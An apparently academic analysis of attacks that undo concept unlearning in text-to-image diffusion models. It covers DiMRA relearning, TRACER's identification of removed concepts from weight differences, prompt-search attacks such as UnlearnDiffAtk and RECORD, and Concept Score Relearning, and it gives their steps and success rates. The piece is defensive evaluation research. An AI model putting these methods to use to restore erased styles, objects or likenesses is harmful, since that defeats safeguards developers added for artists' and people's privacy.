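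### Knowing the format without knowing the concept

A threat model should record the prompt format and the identity of the removed concept separately. An attacker learns from the format what users can ask for, and needs the concept's identity to know which of those requests the developer wanted to block. Yuan and colleagues assume the attacker knows the format but not the identity. Withholding the identity makes little difference on CIFAR-10, because the attacker can start by finding which of the ten labels is missing. Under the same assumptions, an attacker knows far less about an ordinary text-to-image model.

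Yuan and colleagues knew which concept had been unlearned and used that knowledge in their experiments. They generated the auxiliary set only from prompts in the retain set, which excludes the 20 prompts that name Van Gogh. An attacker without that knowledge would have no reason to leave those prompts out. If the attacker used the unlearned model to make the pictures, the 20 prompts would produce pictures in some other style, labelled "Van Gogh". Training on them would strengthen the link between the name and the other style, and DiMUM, the paper's own defence, works in much the same way. On CIFAR-10, one label in ten would be wrong.

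The error would go the other way with the original model as the generator, which is what Yuan and colleagues used to make their auxiliary pictures. If they had included all 1,000 prompts, the set would have contained 20 pictures of each object in the real Van Gogh style, and recovering the style would then have proved little about the unlearning.

Neither version appears in the paper's experiments. Having two per cent of the pictures mislabelled may not weaken the attack much, and an attacker can avoid the problem by reading the labels first and dropping any that look wrong. The claim that the attack needs no *prior* knowledge of the concept therefore seems fair for a short label list or a template. For free text, a better test of the attack would use an auxiliary set whose makers did not know what to exclude.

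An attacker can also know which concept was removed but not the prompt format, for instance from a news report that a developer has removed a certain painter's style. With Stable Diffusion, this attacker doesn't need the format, because the painter's name is already a usable prompt. Many published attacks start from a known concept.

### How TRACER identifies removed concepts

Deng and colleagues set out to find the identity without being told it. Their method, TRACER, compares weights instead of pictures. They assume that a developer takes a public model with weights $W$, removes an unknown set of concepts with a published method, and releases the edited weights $W'$. The attacker has both sets of weights and a vocabulary $\mathcal{C}$ that contains the removed concepts, but doesn't know how many there are or which unlearning method the developer used. TRACER then works as follows:

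1. It subtracts the two versions of every weight matrix $\ell$ to get $\Delta W_\ell = W'_\ell - W_\ell$, and ignores matrices that have barely changed.

2. It computes $M_\ell = \Delta W_\ell^\top \Delta W_\ell$ for each changed matrix. This shows which inputs the edit affects, because for any input vector $x$

$$x^\top M_\ell\, x = \lVert \Delta W_\ell\, x \rVert^2,$$

which is the squared size of the change in that layer's output. If unlearning altered how the layer treats "church", the vector for "church" gives a large value.

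3. It adds up these matrices to get an overall footprint $G$, after adjusting their strengths so that heavily edited layers don't drown out the others. Only layers that receive the same kind of input can go into one sum. TRACER uses a few probe words to find the layers that receive the encoded prompt directly, and gives each remaining layer a footprint of its own.

4. It inserts every candidate from the vocabulary into five neutral templates, such as "a photo of a church", and averages the resulting vectors. For art styles it can use templates such as "painting by" followed by the name. It then reduces the directions that many words share, which would otherwise make common words look suspicious, and scales every vector to length 1.

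5. It looks for the set of candidates $S$ that best accounts for the footprint. If $P_S$ is the projection onto the space that the candidates' vectors span, the share of the footprint they cover is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\text{tr}(G)}.$$

TRACER starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate that increases this share the most. When there are several footprints, it combines their scores and gives more weight to footprints where one candidate clearly scores highest.

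6. After each addition it measures how far the best remaining candidate stands out from the rest. A sharp drop suggests that the removed concepts have run out, and TRACER takes the number chosen so far as its estimate of how many there were.

The repeated choice in step 5 handles near-synonyms. Suppose a developer removed "church" and "violin", whose vectors are at right angles and account for 70% and 30% of the footprint. The vector for "cathedral" lies close to the one for "church", so on its own it might cover 63%. A simple ranking would put "cathedral" second and miss "violin". Once "church" is in the set, though, "cathedral" adds almost nothing and "violin" adds 30%. When Deng and colleagues replaced the repeated choice with a simple ranking, TRACER found 56% of the removed objects instead of 100% on models from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed five objects.

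TRACER has several settings, including how much to even out the layers and how strongly to suppress the shared directions. An attacker has no solved examples to tune them on, so the program tries 24 combinations and keeps the one in which the leading candidate stands out most.

### How often TRACER is right

Deng and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it names every removed concept and nothing else. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the number of objects removed together. A dash means they didn't test the combination, because the unlearning method stopped working properly with that many objects.

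| Unlearning method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing, ScaPre | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MACE, Sculpting, FIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| ConceptPrune | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 100 | 100 | 94 | – | – |
| SPEED, STEREO | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn, Meta-Unlearning | 100 | – | – | – | – |

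The results for art styles were similar. TRACER made errors only with ten styles removed by Erased Stable Diffusion, where it was right 92% of the time. It also worked on the newer models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, where its lowest accuracy was 94%. A search takes seconds because the program never generates a picture.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. For Erased Stable Diffusion with five objects, the main results give 94% and a later comparison gives 100%. For ConceptPrune with five objects, TRACER named the exact set every time but got the number of objects right only 98% of the time, which is impossible if both figures describe the same models. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, but the conflicts don't affect the overall finding that the edits leave a readable trace.

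The method subtracts the original weights $W$, so an attacker must have them, and they must come from the released model's immediate predecessor. Someone who compared an unlearned UnlearnCanvas model with the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 would see the effects of 20,000 steps of training on stylised pictures mixed in with those of the unlearning. Deng and colleagues don't test such a case.

TRACER also needs the removed concept's name to be in its vocabulary. If the name is missing, TRACER can only return other words, perhaps related ones. The standard vocabulary for objects was the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it includes all the removed objects. Deng and colleagues ran the program on up to 70,000 entries to measure its speed, but the accuracy figures probably describe a search among 1,000 names. An extension builds phrases of up to three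 words from the tokenizer's word list, which comes with the model. This would help with a painter's full name, but the paper doesn't report the extension's accuracy.

An attacker who holds the original weights can already generate the removed concept, so TRACER is mainly useful for learning what the developer chose to remove. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes certain people's likenesses to protect their privacy. The original model can depict many people, and TRACER might reveal which of them the developer wanted to protect. This example best explains why the attack matters, but it is still untested, because Deng and colleagues left faces out of their evaluation after finding that the unlearning methods they tried damaged too much else.

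### Whether hiding the format would help

If a prompt format helps an attacker, a developer might consider not documenting it. Cryptographers have long objected to defences of this kind. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the secrecy of the tables, code books and devices, which many officers had to carry and an enemy might capture in battle. He accepted a secret key because the correspondents could change it at will.

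In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version of the principle as a rule that a cipher's security should lie only in the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else as public. He also concludes from Kerckhoffs's rules that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning. According to the paper, anyone who tests a defence should assume that the attacker knows how it works, and anyone whose defence relies on a secret should justify that reliance. One of its conditions for such a secret is that an attacker shouldn't be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

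A prompt format meets none of these criteria. Every legitimate user needs it, so it is shared as widely as the model. The developer can't replace it without retraining, and the old model files would still work with the old format. An attacker with the weights can also work out much of it. A network that takes class labels usually stores one vector for each, so the attacker can count the labels and try them in turn.

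There is little to hide about how most text-to-image models are prompted. Hugging Face's model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives an example prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars and notes that the model works less well in languages other than English. This weakly supports the claim by Yuan and colleagues that developers commonly document the prompt format. Their assumption also includes the "available classes", which the card doesn't list. UnlearnCanvas does publish its styles and objects along with the template, because it is a benchmark. An attacker in the UnlearnCanvas experiment therefore starts with more information than someone who has only read the Stable Diffusion card.

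The identity of the removed concept is a better candidate for secrecy, since only the developer needs to know it. Secrecy could slow down an attacker who faces a free-text model and has no copy of the original. It would do little to protect a model with ten labels, and TRACER can probably recover the concept wherever the original weights are public. Someone testing a defence should therefore assume that the attacker knows the concept, unless the developer can explain why the attacker wouldn't find it. The developer still doesn't have to publish the list of removed concepts. If it names artists who asked for their styles to be removed, there is a case for keeping it private however strong the unlearning is.

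## Running a relearning attack within these assumptions

An attacker who holds the weights and knows the prompt format can train the model further in the same way that its developers trained it. Yuan and colleagues built their attack on this and called it DiMRA, for Diffusion Model Relearning Attack. It has three steps:

1. The attacker collects an auxiliary set $D_{au}$ of pictures with their labels or prompts. This is either the leaked retain set or a set with a similar distribution.
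2. The attacker trains the unlearned model further by minimising the ordinary noise-prediction loss $L(\theta)$, with $D_{au}$ in place of the original dataset $D$.
3. The attacker prompts the model for the removed concept and looks at the pictures.

This loss does not include the removed concept. For example, an attacker who wants to recover automobiles trains on birds, cats and trucks, so if the attack succeeds, the reason must be how the unlearning changed the weights.

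### Two kinds of unlearning loss

Yuan and colleagues reduce the existing fine-tuning methods to two loss functions. Both include a retain loss $L_r$, the ordinary loss on the retain set, weighted by $\beta$. They differ in how they use the unlearning set $D_u$, whose labels are $c_u$.

Loss-raising methods train the model to predict noise badly on pictures of the removed concept:

$$L_1(\theta) = \beta L_r(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c_u)\in D_u,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_u)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

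Substitution methods train the model to treat the removed label like a harmless one, $c'_r$:

$$L_2(\theta) = \beta L_r(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c_u)\in D_u,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c'_r)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_u)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

For a noisy picture of an automobile, the program computes the model's prediction under the label "bird" and adjusts the prediction under "automobile" to match it. The "sg" (stop gradient) holds the bird prediction fixed during each step.

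Sfront is the paper's example of a loss-raising method. The paper counts five others as substitution methods: SalUn, CA, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), EraseDiff (EDiff) and Scissorhands (SHS). SalUn fits well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, add the restriction that only the weights with most influence on the removed data change. Several of the others fit less well:

- Sfront raises the loss less and less as it runs. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, where the method is called SFR-on, multiply the loss-raising term by a factor that falls to zero by the end of training, partly to stop the model from breaking down.
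- ESD uses no retain set. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, take the target from a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays the same throughout training.
- SHS looks more like a loss-raising method. *Scissorhands* (2024) resets the weights that matter most to the removed pictures, then repairs the model while keeping its loss on those pictures high.
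- CA has two variants. According to *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), one of them pairs the removed prompt with pictures of a more general concept and applies the standard training loss. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the other variant works better.

EDiff, from *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024), is closer to the general pattern, but it adjusts the balance between retaining and forgetting at every update instead of fixing $\beta$.

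These details matter because the explanation of why DiMRA works depends on the shape of the losses in the two formulas.

### Why training on other pictures might undo unlearning

The argument runs as follows:

1. The original weights are at a local optimum of the ordinary loss, so small changes to them make the model's predictions worse.
2. The unlearning term pushes the weights away from that optimum.
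3. The retain loss keeps them near it.
4. The unlearning term never converges, so the weights don't settle at a new optimum.
5. When the attacker drops the unlearning term and trains on similar pictures, the weights move back to the old optimum, and the model can draw the concept again.

Yuan and colleagues do not prove any of these steps. They argue for the fourth step based on the form of the losses and offer their experiments as support for it.

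The argument is sound for the loss-raising formula, because a squared error has no upper limit and training can keep lowering $L_1$ by making the predictions on removed pictures worse. The case against $L_2$ is weaker. The paper points out that at low noise the picture is still plainly an automobile, which makes the model's prediction under "bird" a meaningless target, but the model can still reach that target. If it treated "automobile" exactly as it treats "bird", the unlearning term would be zero, and the retain loss wouldn't prevent this because the retain set has no pictures labelled "automobile". So $L_2$ has a minimum in principle, but it is unclear how close training gets to it in a few thousand steps.

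ESD is a problem for the third step because it has no retain loss to keep the weights close to the original, yet it was one of the easiest methods to reverse. Its weights may stay close simply because Gandikota and colleagues trained for only 1,000 updates, on one picture each, with a small learning rate.

The fifth step needs an explanation of why the weights would return to the old optimum, because many other sets of weights would also do well on birds, cats and trucks, including some that draw a bird for "automobile". A plausible reason is that the model uses the same weights for many concepts, so training that repairs its trucks also repairs its automobiles. One result from Fan and colleagues is consistent with the idea that the weights can return to an old optimum. They trained an original CIFAR-10 model further on only the retained classes, and it still drew the airplanes it was supposed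 to forget.

Yuan and colleagues do not measure the distances between the original, unlearned and attacked weights, which would be the most direct test. *Erased but Recoverable* comes closer. It first trains the original Stable Diffusion further on unrelated concepts to find attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) whose outputs hardly change. It then trains several unlearned models further and compares each head's output with the original model's. For every unlearning method tested, the 30 most stable heads are closer to the original than 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. This supports a partial return to the original model, in some heads more than others. However, part of the difference could have existed before the further training, if unlearning had changed the stable heads less.

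There is one mathematical proof on the subject, for a much simpler model. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, replace the network with a single matrix $W$ and treat the removed concept as a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$ on which unlearning has reduced $W$ to zero. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of directions that the later training data produces, the part of the training gradient that lies in $\mathcal{C}$ satisfies

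$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}(\nabla_W L_t)\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})},$$

where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part in $\mathcal{C}$, $\alpha_t$ plays the role of $\bar\alpha_t$ above, and $\gamma$ measures how much $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ overlap. They conclude that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable.

The inequality gives less than that, because $\gamma$ is the *smallest* overlap over all the directions in $\mathcal{S}$. If a single direction has no overlap, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. This always happens when the training data covers more directions than the concept does. Even a large gradient would show only that the weights will change in the removed directions, not that they will change back. The paper leaves open whether the analysis extends to nonlinear models.

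So the evidence for DiMRA is experimental, and the account of optima is a hypothesis about why it works.

### Recovering CIFAR-10 classes

Yuan and colleagues removed five CIFAR-10 classes, one at a time, and attacked each unlearned model for 60,000 steps with each of two auxiliary sets. The leaked set was the retain set itself, with 45,000 training images. The similar set was the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the removed class.

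Before the attack, the classifier detected the class in none of the 1,000 pictures generated with the removed label. The table gives the highest recovery rate during the attack, in per cent, first for the leaked set and then for the similar set.

| Method and unlearning steps | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sfront, 1,000 | 99.6 / 90.8 | 100 / 91.8 | 100 / 98.0 | 100 / 95.9 | 100 / 99.7 |
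| Sfront, 2,000 | 97.4 / 36.6 | 96.0 / 64.2 | 99.9 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 92.0 | 100 / 99.7 |
| SalUn, 10,000 | 64.7 / 27.7 | 74.7 / 45.2 | 80.7 / 50.1 | 91.6 / 67.0 | 86.6 / 71.8 |
| SalUn, 20,000 | 18.7 / 4.2 | 37.3 / 13.5 | 53.7 / 31.3 | 81.3 / 69.1 | 65.7 / 45.6 |

Sfront failed almost completely against an attacker with the leaked set. SalUn did better, especially after 20,000 steps, when the recovery rate for automobiles was 37.3% with the leaked set and 13.5% with the similar one. The attack recovered animals more often than vehicles. Testing only airplanes would have made SalUn look nearly safe against an attacker with similar data, while testing only cats would have shown it failing about seven times in ten.

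The leaked set is also five times as large as the similar set, so the gap between 37.3% and 13.5% doesn't measure the effect of the leak alone. If the attack used batches of 128 pictures, as the original training did, 60,000 steps would go through the leaked set about 170 times and the similar set about 850 times. Some of the gap could come from repeating the smaller set so often. To isolate the effect of the leak, an experimenter could repeat the attack with 9,000 pictures from the leaked set. An attacker who generates pictures wouldn't be limited to a small set, because they could make 45,000 as easily as 9,000.

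The low figures also need a control that Yuan and colleagues do not include, which is a model never trained on the removed class. Fan and colleagues treat a model retrained from scratch without the removed data as the gold standard for unlearning, and when they gave such a model the label "airplane", it drew unrelated pictures. If someone ran DiMRA on a model never trained on automobiles, the classifier might still count a few of its trucks as automobiles. This would not affect Sfront's results, but it could account for some of SalUn's 13.5%.

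The unlearning runs were also much longer than the methods' designers would expect. To remove a CIFAR-10 class, Huang and colleagues needed 50 steps of their own method, Sfront, and 1,000 steps of SalUn. Yuan and colleagues used at least twenty times as many steps for Sfront and ten times as many for SalUn. Doubling the number of unlearning steps lowered the recovery rate in 17 of the 20 comparisons in the table, so both methods would probably be easier to reverse at their usual settings. Sfront's poor pictures after 2,000 steps may also be due more to the length of the run than to the method.

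### Recovering the Van Gogh style

The art-style experiment covers more methods and a much larger model. Yuan and colleagues removed the Van Gogh style from the UnlearnCanvas model, and each method reduced the share of Van Gogh pictures to 2% or less. They then attacked it for 10,000 steps with generated pictures of the other 49 styles. The table shows the highest recovery rate during the attack for each number of unlearning steps.

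| Method | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| EDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| SHS | 60% | 35% | 12% |

About 400 attack steps were enough to reverse CA, ESD and EDiff. The ESD result contradicts the claim by Gandikota and colleagues in the original paper that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They were comparing ESD with filters and steering methods, which a user can switch off, and that comparison was fair. But ESD fails completely against a user who trains the weights, even when it is applied for the 1,000 steps they recommended.

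SalUn and SHS look much stronger after 5,000 unlearning steps. That is a long run for an unlearning method, a quarter of the 20,000 steps that Zhang and colleagues needed to teach Stable Diffusion all the styles. Yuan and colleagues consider 1,000 or 2,000 steps appropriate and include 5,000 to see the effect of a longer run. After 1,000 or 2,000 steps, the style came back in at least a third of the pictures for all five methods.

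Longer unlearning cut SalUn's recovery rate from 78% to 9%. It isn't obvious why this would happen if these losses never converge and the weights merely drift. The training may have been converging slowly, or it may have moved the weights too far for 10,000 steps to bring them back.

The paper's own test of convergence doesn't settle this. For three of these methods, the experimenters chose Abstractionism as the replacement style and counted how many pictures the attacked model still drew in it when prompted for Van Gogh. For SalUn after 5,000 steps, the share fell as low as 40%. They take a low share as a sign of poor convergence, but they measure it during the attack, when a picture that has gone back to Van Gogh is unlikely to count as Abstractionism. The share therefore partly restates the result it is supposed to explain. For SalUn, however, the share of Van Gogh pictures never exceeded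 9%, so at least half of the pictures at the low point were in neither style, and in those the attack had disturbed the replacement without restoring the original.

### The same effect without an attacker

DiMRA's central finding has independent support, some of it from more than a year earlier. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied what happens when a developer unlearns a concept and later trains the model on something else, without intending to bring the concept back. They removed automobiles, ships and birds together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained the model on other objects, and measured how often the removed objects appeared when prompted for. In a separate test, they removed the film character Iron Man and trained on other characters. The table shows some of the results.

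| Method | Objects, before further training | Objects, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19% | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| EDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0% | 37% |
| SHS | 40% | 99.9% | 0% | 13% |
| SalUn | 83% | 91% | 0% | 10% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The three objects came back almost completely after ESD, EDiff and SHS, but Iron Man came back in fewer than half of the pictures. (SalUn had barely removed the objects.) The recovery rate for one concept is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another, and results from one art style are a weak basis for ranking five unlearning methods.

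Unified Concept Editing held up well. It calculates its changes to the attention weights directly from a formula instead of training towards them. Yuan and colleagues class it as filter-based and leave it out, so they may have missed the most resistant of the existing methods. However, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a study by George and colleagues in which training on arbitrary concepts revived the removed content after every method they examined.

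Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed six styles one after another. Later removals partly brought back styles the model had already unlearned. Many kinds of change to the weights, including further unlearning, seem able to disturb earlier unlearning.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect the result. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a defence meant to slow relearning under plain gradient descent. When the attacker used Adam, which is more common in practice, Stable Diffusion models with this defence were about as easy to relearn as models without it. Anyone who reports that a defence held for 10,000 steps should therefore name the optimiser.

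### Where the experiments depart from the assumptions

The experiments of Yuan and colleagues differ from their own description of the attacker in ways that pull the results in different directions.

The most important difference is that the experimenters generated the pictures for the art-style experiment with the original model, assuming that unlearning leaves the other styles intact. Some unlearning methods also alter other styles. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that if an attacker generated auxiliary pictures with a model unlearned by ESD, nearly a fifth of them could have the wrong style for their prompt.

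A deeper problem is that training the unlearned model on its own pictures might not undo the unlearning. If its noise predictions were exactly right for the pictures it generates, training on them would produce no change on average, because there would be no error to correct. Real models' predictions are not exact, and guidance makes their pictures differ from what they learned, so some training signal would remain, but it might not point back towards the original weights. Pictures from the original model reflect what those weights produce, so training on them could pull the unlearned model in that direction. The recovery rates for Van Gogh may therefore be higher than an attacker with only the unlearned model could achieve. Repeating the attack with pictures from each unlearned model would show how much higher.

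The CIFAR-10 experiment avoids this problem because its similar set consists of real photographs. However, the removed class has to be left out of that set, which an attacker could do only after finding out what it was. An attacker who did not know would have an advantage, because ordinary photographs collected for all ten labels would include real automobiles, and the model would learn the class from them. The experimenters were right to exclude these pictures, but the resulting rates probably understate what such an attacker could achieve.

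Reporting the highest recovery rate also favours the attacker. This makes sense for judging a defence, because an attacker can save the model at many points and keep the best version. But the attacker must be able to recognise the best version, which is harder without knowing what to look for.

It also inflates small numbers. The style classifier gets three guesses among 50 or 60 styles, so evenly spread guesses would include Van Gogh 5% or 6% of the time. If each rate comes from 100 pictures, as the Abstractionism figures do, and the true rate is 5%, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of 20 independent checks would show 9% or more. SalUn's 9% after 5,000 unlearning steps could therefore be little more than chance, but the rates near 100% are far too high to explain this way.

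### An attacker who generates every style

The experiments also leave out the attacker who doesn't know which style is missing and so runs all 1,000 prompts through the unlearned model. At 20 pictures per prompt, 400 of the 20,000 pictures would show the replacement style under a Van Gogh prompt. Suppose that this style is Abstractionism. The attacker's loss then has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = 0.98\,L_{\text{other}}(\theta) + 0.02\,L_{\text{sub}}(\theta)$$

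$L_{\text{other}}$ is the noise-prediction loss on the 49 retained styles, and $L_{\text{sub}}$ is the same loss on the 400 substitutes with their Van Gogh prompts.

At the start of the attack, $L_{\text{sub}}$ is already low because the model produced those pictures for those prompts. It rises if the Van Gogh style starts to return, because a model that associates those prompts with Van Gogh predicts the noise in an Abstractionist picture less well. From then on, every substitute in a batch trains the model towards the replacement again. The original weights, which the attack is meant to recover, no longer minimise the attacker's loss.

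The substitutes make up only 2% of the pictures, but they act directly on the response to "Van Gogh", while the other 98% affect it only indirectly, through weights that the styles share. At eight pictures per step, 10,000 steps would include 1,600 substitutes. Gandikota and colleagues removed a whole style with 1,000 updates on single pictures. Their loss and learning rate were different, so this doesn't show that the attack would fail, but it suggests that 1,600 substitutes could weaken it noticeably. The effect should be stronger on CIFAR-10, where substitutes would make up a tenth of the set.

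An attacker who suspected this could get around it without first identifying the style. They could split the 50 styles into two halves, train one copy of the model on each half, and check whether any style in the *other* half had changed. One of the two copies would never receive a substitute for Van Gogh. This requires a second training run and leaves each copy with an auxiliary set of about half as many styles, which might weaken the attack. It is hard to predict by how much, because Yuan and colleagues did not vary the number of styles in the set.

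## Comparing attackers with more or less access

Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who can train the released weights but has no images of the removed concept. Other researchers have tested unlearned models against attackers who can only send prompts and against attackers who also have the original model. More access did not always bring better results, and some white-box attacks did worse than attacks that did not use the weights.

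Three of these attacks search for a prompt by computing gradients through the unlearned model, without changing its weights. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) introduced Concept Inversion. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which later papers often use as a white-box baseline. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECORD to find prompts that work more reliably.

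The remaining attackers differ in what they can access and when. Concept Score Relearning, which Tae and colleagues released in September 2026, trains the weights using the original model. BEAP, from *Erased but Exploitable* by Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), uses only prompts and the images they produce. Mansi and colleagues divide existing prompt attacks between a static attacker and an adaptive one. The attacker in *Erased but Not Forgotten* by Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) acts before the unlearning. The table describes these attackers by the five fields and includes DiMRA for comparison.

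| Attack or attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Data | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Inversion | A new "word" that brings the concept back | Reads and differentiates the weights | The concept and the unlearning method | A few pictures of the concept | "Moderately significant" computing power |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A few extra tokens that make a blocked prompt work | Reads and differentiates the weights | The concept and a blocked prompt | One picture of the concept per prompt | Three to five added tokens |
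| RECORD | A prompt that works from any starting noise | As above, plus the original model | The concept | Pictures from the original model | No limit stated |
| Concept Score Relearning | Weights that draw the concept on request | Changes the weights; also has the original model | The concept, but not the unlearning method | Pictures from the original model | Enough computation to train the model |
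| DiMRA | Weights that draw the concept on request | Changes the weights | The prompt format | Pictures without the concept | No limit stated |
| BEAP | A reworded prompt that works | Queries only | The concept | None; uses a language model and picture detectors | 100 queries per starting prompt |
| Static attacker | At least one prompt that works | None while preparing the prompts | The concept | Substitute models | No limit stated |
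| Adaptive attacker | At least one prompt that works | Reads and differentiates the weights | The concept, architecture and unlearning method | Depends on the attack | No limit stated |
| Planted trigger | A secret trigger that survives later unlearning | Before unlearning: the training data or the weights. Afterwards: queries | Which concept someone will remove | Mislabelled pictures, if working through the data | No limit stated |

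All these papers report a success rate, but a success gives some attackers more than others. An attacker who searches for prompts gets one working prompt, while an attacker who trains the model gets weights that may respond to any ordinary prompt for the concept.

### Searching for a prompt with the weights in hand

The Concept Inversion threat model explicitly bars the attacker from changing the weights. The paper's reason is that fine-tuning on enough pictures of the concept would trivially restore it. The attacker can find a few such pictures with an image search.

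The attack adds one new word to the model's vocabulary. It starts with an arbitrary vector for that word and adjusts it until the unlearned model predicts the noise in the example pictures well. The adjustments use gradient steps like those described earlier for prompt vectors. The attacker then prompts the model with "a photo of" followed by the new word.

The paper tested this on ten kinds of object, with 500 pictures of each. On models unlearned with Erased Stable Diffusion, a classifier recognised the removed object in 0.2% of pictures before the attack and 60.1% after it, compared with 77.9% for the original model. The result was similar for Unified Concept Editing, where the rate rose from 2.9% to 59.4%. Results varied widely between objects. After Erased Stable Diffusion, the attack produced recognisable churches more often than the original model had (87.4% against 79.6%), but recognisable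 golf balls in only 28.6% of pictures, against 96.2% for the original model.

A learned word might add new information to the model instead of recovering what the model already contained. The paper tested this by training two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without any examples of one digit. The attack worked much worse on the digit left out of that model's training data. The DiMRA experiments lack this kind of control.

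UnlearnDiffAtk searches among existing tokens instead of learning a vector, and puts a few of them in front of a prompt that the unlearned model blocks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues derive it from the observation that a diffusion model can act as a classifier. Let $E(c)$ be the unlearned model's average error when it predicts the noise in a target picture $x$ under prompt $c$:

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad p(c \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-E(c)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

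The lower the error under a prompt, the higher the probability the model assigns to that prompt describing the picture. The attacker takes a picture $x$ in the removed style and looks for the prompt $c'$ that maximises $p(c' \mid x)$. Comparing $c'$ with every other prompt would take too long, so the derivation replaces the objective with a bound in which only the error $E(c')$ depends on the attacker's choice. The attacker then minimises $E(c')$, as Concept Inversion also does, so the two attacks differ mainly in where they search.

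UnlearnDiffAtk needs only a suitable picture, not the original model. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well against an unlearned version of 1.4 as pictures from 1.4 itself. Against Erased Stable Diffusion, the attack raised the share of Van Gogh prompts that produced a recognisable Van Gogh from 2% to 32% when the style had to be the classifier's top answer, and from 16% to 76% when it only had to be in the top three. The share rose from 14% to 60% for churches and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks.

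These tests kept the seed that came with each prompt. A seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, so a prompt that works with one seed may fail with another. Beerens and colleagues made 50 attack prompts per concept without limiting the search to one seed, then generated ten images from each prompt. The table shows some of their results for Erased Stable Diffusion. P4D is another white-box prompt search, which uses the original model as a reference.

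| Removed concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh style | 3.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 64.0% |
| Church | 20.2% | 24.6% | 4.8% | 75.2% |
| Garbage truck | 6.2% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 38.8% |
| Parachute | 0.8% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 44.6% |

For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk did worse than no attack. The test also put it at a disadvantage by using 64-token prompts that mostly started out random, whereas the original version adds three tokens to a complete sentence. RECORD changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tries them, and keeps the best one only if it brings the unlearned model's predictions closer to the original model's.

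An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can choose the seed, so a prompt that works with only one seed is enough to produce the image they want. A customer of a hosted service often can't choose the seed, and would need a prompt that works across different seeds, like RECORD's.

### Copying the concept back from the original model

Concept Score Relearning assumes more access than any of these prompt searches. The attacker has the unlearned weights, the original weights and the name of the concept, but doesn't need to know how the developer unlearned the concept or which weights changed.

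The attack first generates a few dozen pictures of the concept with the original model $\theta_p$ and adds noise to them. For each noisy picture it computes a target:

$$\tau = \epsilon_{\theta_p}(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_p}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_p}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

It then trains the unlearned model until its prediction for the concept matches $\tau$, which is the classifier-free guidance formula with weight $s$. At $s=1$ the unlearned model learns to copy the original's prediction, and at larger $s$ it learns an exaggerated version. Erased Stable Diffusion trains towards almost the same expression, but with a minus sign in front of the term in brackets, so this attack is close to running that unlearning method in reverse.

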